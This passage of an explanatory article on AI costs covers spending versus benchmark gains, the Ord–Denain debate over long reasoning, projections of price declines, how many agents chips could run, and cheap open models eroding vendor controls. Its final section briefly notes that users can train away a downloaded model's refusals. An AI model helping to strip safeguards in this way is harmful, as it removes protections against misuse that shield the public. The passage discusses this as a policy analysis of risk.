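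The estimate for γ on GPQA Diamond is 0.57. If the logarithm of cost is to base 10, which fits the paper's rates of price decline, spending 10 times as much is associated with a gain of 0.57 on the logit scale. This is about the same as the gain from ten months of progress at constant cost.

The estimate that about half of progress is linked to higher spending applies to cost-efficient models at every price. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, the coefficient is 1.00 whether or not the regression includes cost, so record-setters that cost more than the trend did not score better than the trend. Seven models provide only weak evidence, but this result means the study doesn't establish that half of the progress in record scores came from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues also compare the record-setters' 1.00 with the cost-adjusted 0.68 for cost-efficient models, which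 puts the share linked to spending at about a third.

The regressions also don't show that spending caused the gains. Vendors can charge more for better models, which would produce the same link between price and score.

The same paper also tracks the best score available under a fixed budget, a simpler check that doesn't depend on regressions. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a budget has levelled off, but on the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1 model had scored about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. This training may have made models better at mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of each answer. Whether it does so is central to a dispute about the future cost of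 AI.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of longer reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in late 2025 that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Customers then get the benefit only if they pay for the extra tokens. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI summarised and answered this argument in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*

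Ord's concern comes from the difference between paying for training once and paying for reasoning on every request. If a developer spends $1 billion on training, that is 1 cent per request over 100 billion requests, and a tenth of a cent over a trillion. But if longer reasoning adds 10 cents to each request, it still adds 10 cents at the higher volume, so the total cost of that reasoning grows tenfold.

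Ord also argued that reinforcement learning yields little for the computing power it takes. His main evidence is two charts OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times as much inference raises the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to about 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so training alone would need two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much, to go from 20% to 80%. Ord found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with this. He concluded that developers would soon exhaust the gains from more training, and that further progress would depend on paying for longer reasoning.

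Denain agrees that buying more inference is often more efficient than doing more training when a model can already solve a problem by thinking longer. He also agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first users of a new ability may have to pay a lot. His main objection is that the cost does not stay high. Developers can train small models on the reasoning of large ones, improve the software that runs the models and move to better chips. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

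His example is FrontierMath. Scoring roughly 27% took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. At list prices of $4.40 and $14 per million output tokens, the total cost fell from about $190 to $70 in eight months.

Two runs on one benchmark are weak evidence of a general trend, and TechSpot later reported that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 before dropping sharply. Epoch's September study, published seven months after Denain's reply, gives him stronger support. He had estimated the overall decline at very roughly 5 to 10 times per year, and the study, which counts every reasoning token, estimated it at 13 times per year.

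Denain also criticises Ord's related analysis of costs on the test suite of METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Every model in that analysis was among the best in the world when it came out, so the comparison shows what new abilities cost at first but can't show how the cost of an old one changes.

The initial cost means little until it is compared with the cost of paying a person, a point Denain credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 that a person would do for $50, and a later model does a ten-hour job for $50 that a person would do for $500. The cost per task has risen 10-fold, but AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. If the ten-hour job instead cost $400 in tokens, most of the saving would be gone. Only a cost increase like that supports the worry that longer reasoning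 will make AI uneconomic.

Denain replies that the data on the returns to training are too sparse to support the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts contain few points, and the company removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Training methods have probably also improved since o1. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing power as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient at first, because it was a small share of the total cost.

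Ord's and Denain's positions on what buyers pay are compatible. A customer who always wants the newest ability pays for long reasoning every year, as Ord expects, and MIT's figures on record-setting models support this. Denain expects the price of a fixed ability to fall sharply, and Epoch's figures show that it does. The two disagree about whether progress will slow once longer reasoning gets too expensive. MIT's results on this are mixed. At constant cost, progress was about half as fast on science questions but only slightly slower in mathematics and programming.

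Denain also gives reasons to doubt his own side. Price declines may slow because a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to work well as an agent. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be brittle but do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of dependable work.

### How long until a new ability is cheap?

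Imagine that a model can do some task for the first time, at a cost of $1,000. If the cost falls by a factor of 13 every year, the time until it reaches $1 is

t = ln(1,000) / ln(13) = 6.91 / 2.56 = 2.7 years

But the decline slows over time. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given level of ability falls 75-fold per year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They don't say how the slowdown continues after that, and later costs depend on it.

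One possibility is that the logarithmic rate, ln F for an annual factor F, falls in a straight line for two years and then stays at ln 4.7. The cost then drops from $1,000 to $2.84 in two years and reaches $1 eight months later. Another possibility is that the rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year:

rate(t) = ln(75) × e^(−kt), with k = ½ × ln(ln 75 / ln 4.7) = 0.51

The total decline then approaches a limit of ln(75) / k, or about 8.4. Since e^8.4 is roughly 4,500, the cost never falls below about 22 cents.

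| Cost reaches | Steady 13-fold decline | Slows for two years, then 4.7-fold | Keeps slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 11 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| $10 | 22 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| $1 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 cents | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | never |

The slowdown hardly changes the time to reach $1, because faster early price drops offset slower later ones. But the price of a $1,000 task falls to $100 about four months sooner than the steady rate implies, and the last reductions take longer or never happen.

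Denain works through a similar case, an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the fastest rate he considers, a factor of 10 per year, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. On the first of the slowing paths above, it would fall to about $1,300 after one year and $140 after two.

All these times are averages from benchmark questions with known answers. Costs at some levels stay flat for months and then drop suddenly, and the cost of having people check the work may not fall at all. Paying $1 is affordable for a tax return, but a company that runs a $1 task 10,000 times a day would spend $3.65 million a year.

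### How many agents could run

Falling costs also determine how much work the world's chips can do. Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents, each a continuously running session of a model, could run at once on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component whose supply limits AI chip production, into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can serve.

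Stewart reports that today's most capable models could run as 30 to 170 million agents. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. On the same chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could run as about 1.9 billion agents, at least 30 times as many as Claude Fable 5.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. The capable agents would therefore work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the cheaper ones as many as about 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

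These are counts of hours, and Li and Bye point out that the quality of the work varies. None of the models Epoch tested in November met its standard for employees, so an hour of an agent's time generally can't yet replace an hour of a skilled person's. Delays in building data centres could also leave some of the chips idle.

It is unclear whether customers want this much work from agents. If a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion per year. Fivefold annual growth would take developers' revenues to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For the hardware to bring in $1 trillion instead, revenue per unit would have to be 62% to 81% lower than assumed.

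One reader objected to assuming current API prices when prices fall by about half every quarter. The effect on a chip's revenue depends on why prices fall. A chip that serves twice as many agents at half the price per agent earns as much as before, but if competition alone halves the price, it earns half as much. Customers would then get the work of hundreds of millions of agents cheaply, and the companies that bought the chips would bear the loss.

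### Consumer hardware and restricted access

New abilities also spread through open models that people can run on their own computers. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind by a year or less. After buying the card, the owner pays only for electricity. A card that draws 500 watts costs about 8 cents an hour to run at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

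Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best models keep getting more expensive, access may concentrate among people and organisations with large budgets. This is less of a concern if cheap and local models follow a year or so behind, because those with less money then get each ability later, and the wealthy keep a permanent lead only in the newest ones.

The same spread weakens safeguards that depend on few people having access. A vendor that hosts a model can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, and offer a risky new model only to selected organisations. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded a model of similar ability, and a determined user can often train away the refusals its developer built in.

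A high price protects against harmful use for even less time. On the first slowing path above, a harmful task that costs $1,000 when it first becomes possible costs about $27 a year later. Cheap attempts also make up for unreliable models, since a user who can recognise a success can afford to keep trying.

Restricting access therefore gives people time to prepare, perhaps a year before an ability reaches home computers, and its value depends on how they use that time. Software companies, for example, can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have anything comparable. Work on a measure that takes three years to put in place would have to begin well before the ability exists.

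The delay may be longer than a year for the most worrying uses. A small model that matches a large one on a benchmark may still fail at long, unfamiliar jobs, for the reasons Denain gives. Agents also need a lot of memory to keep track of their work, so one graphics card can run only a few at a time. Anyone who wants to run thousands of agents still needs a data centre, whose operator can ask who they are and cut them off. Controls on large-scale computing should therefore remain effective for longer than controls on access to any particular model.
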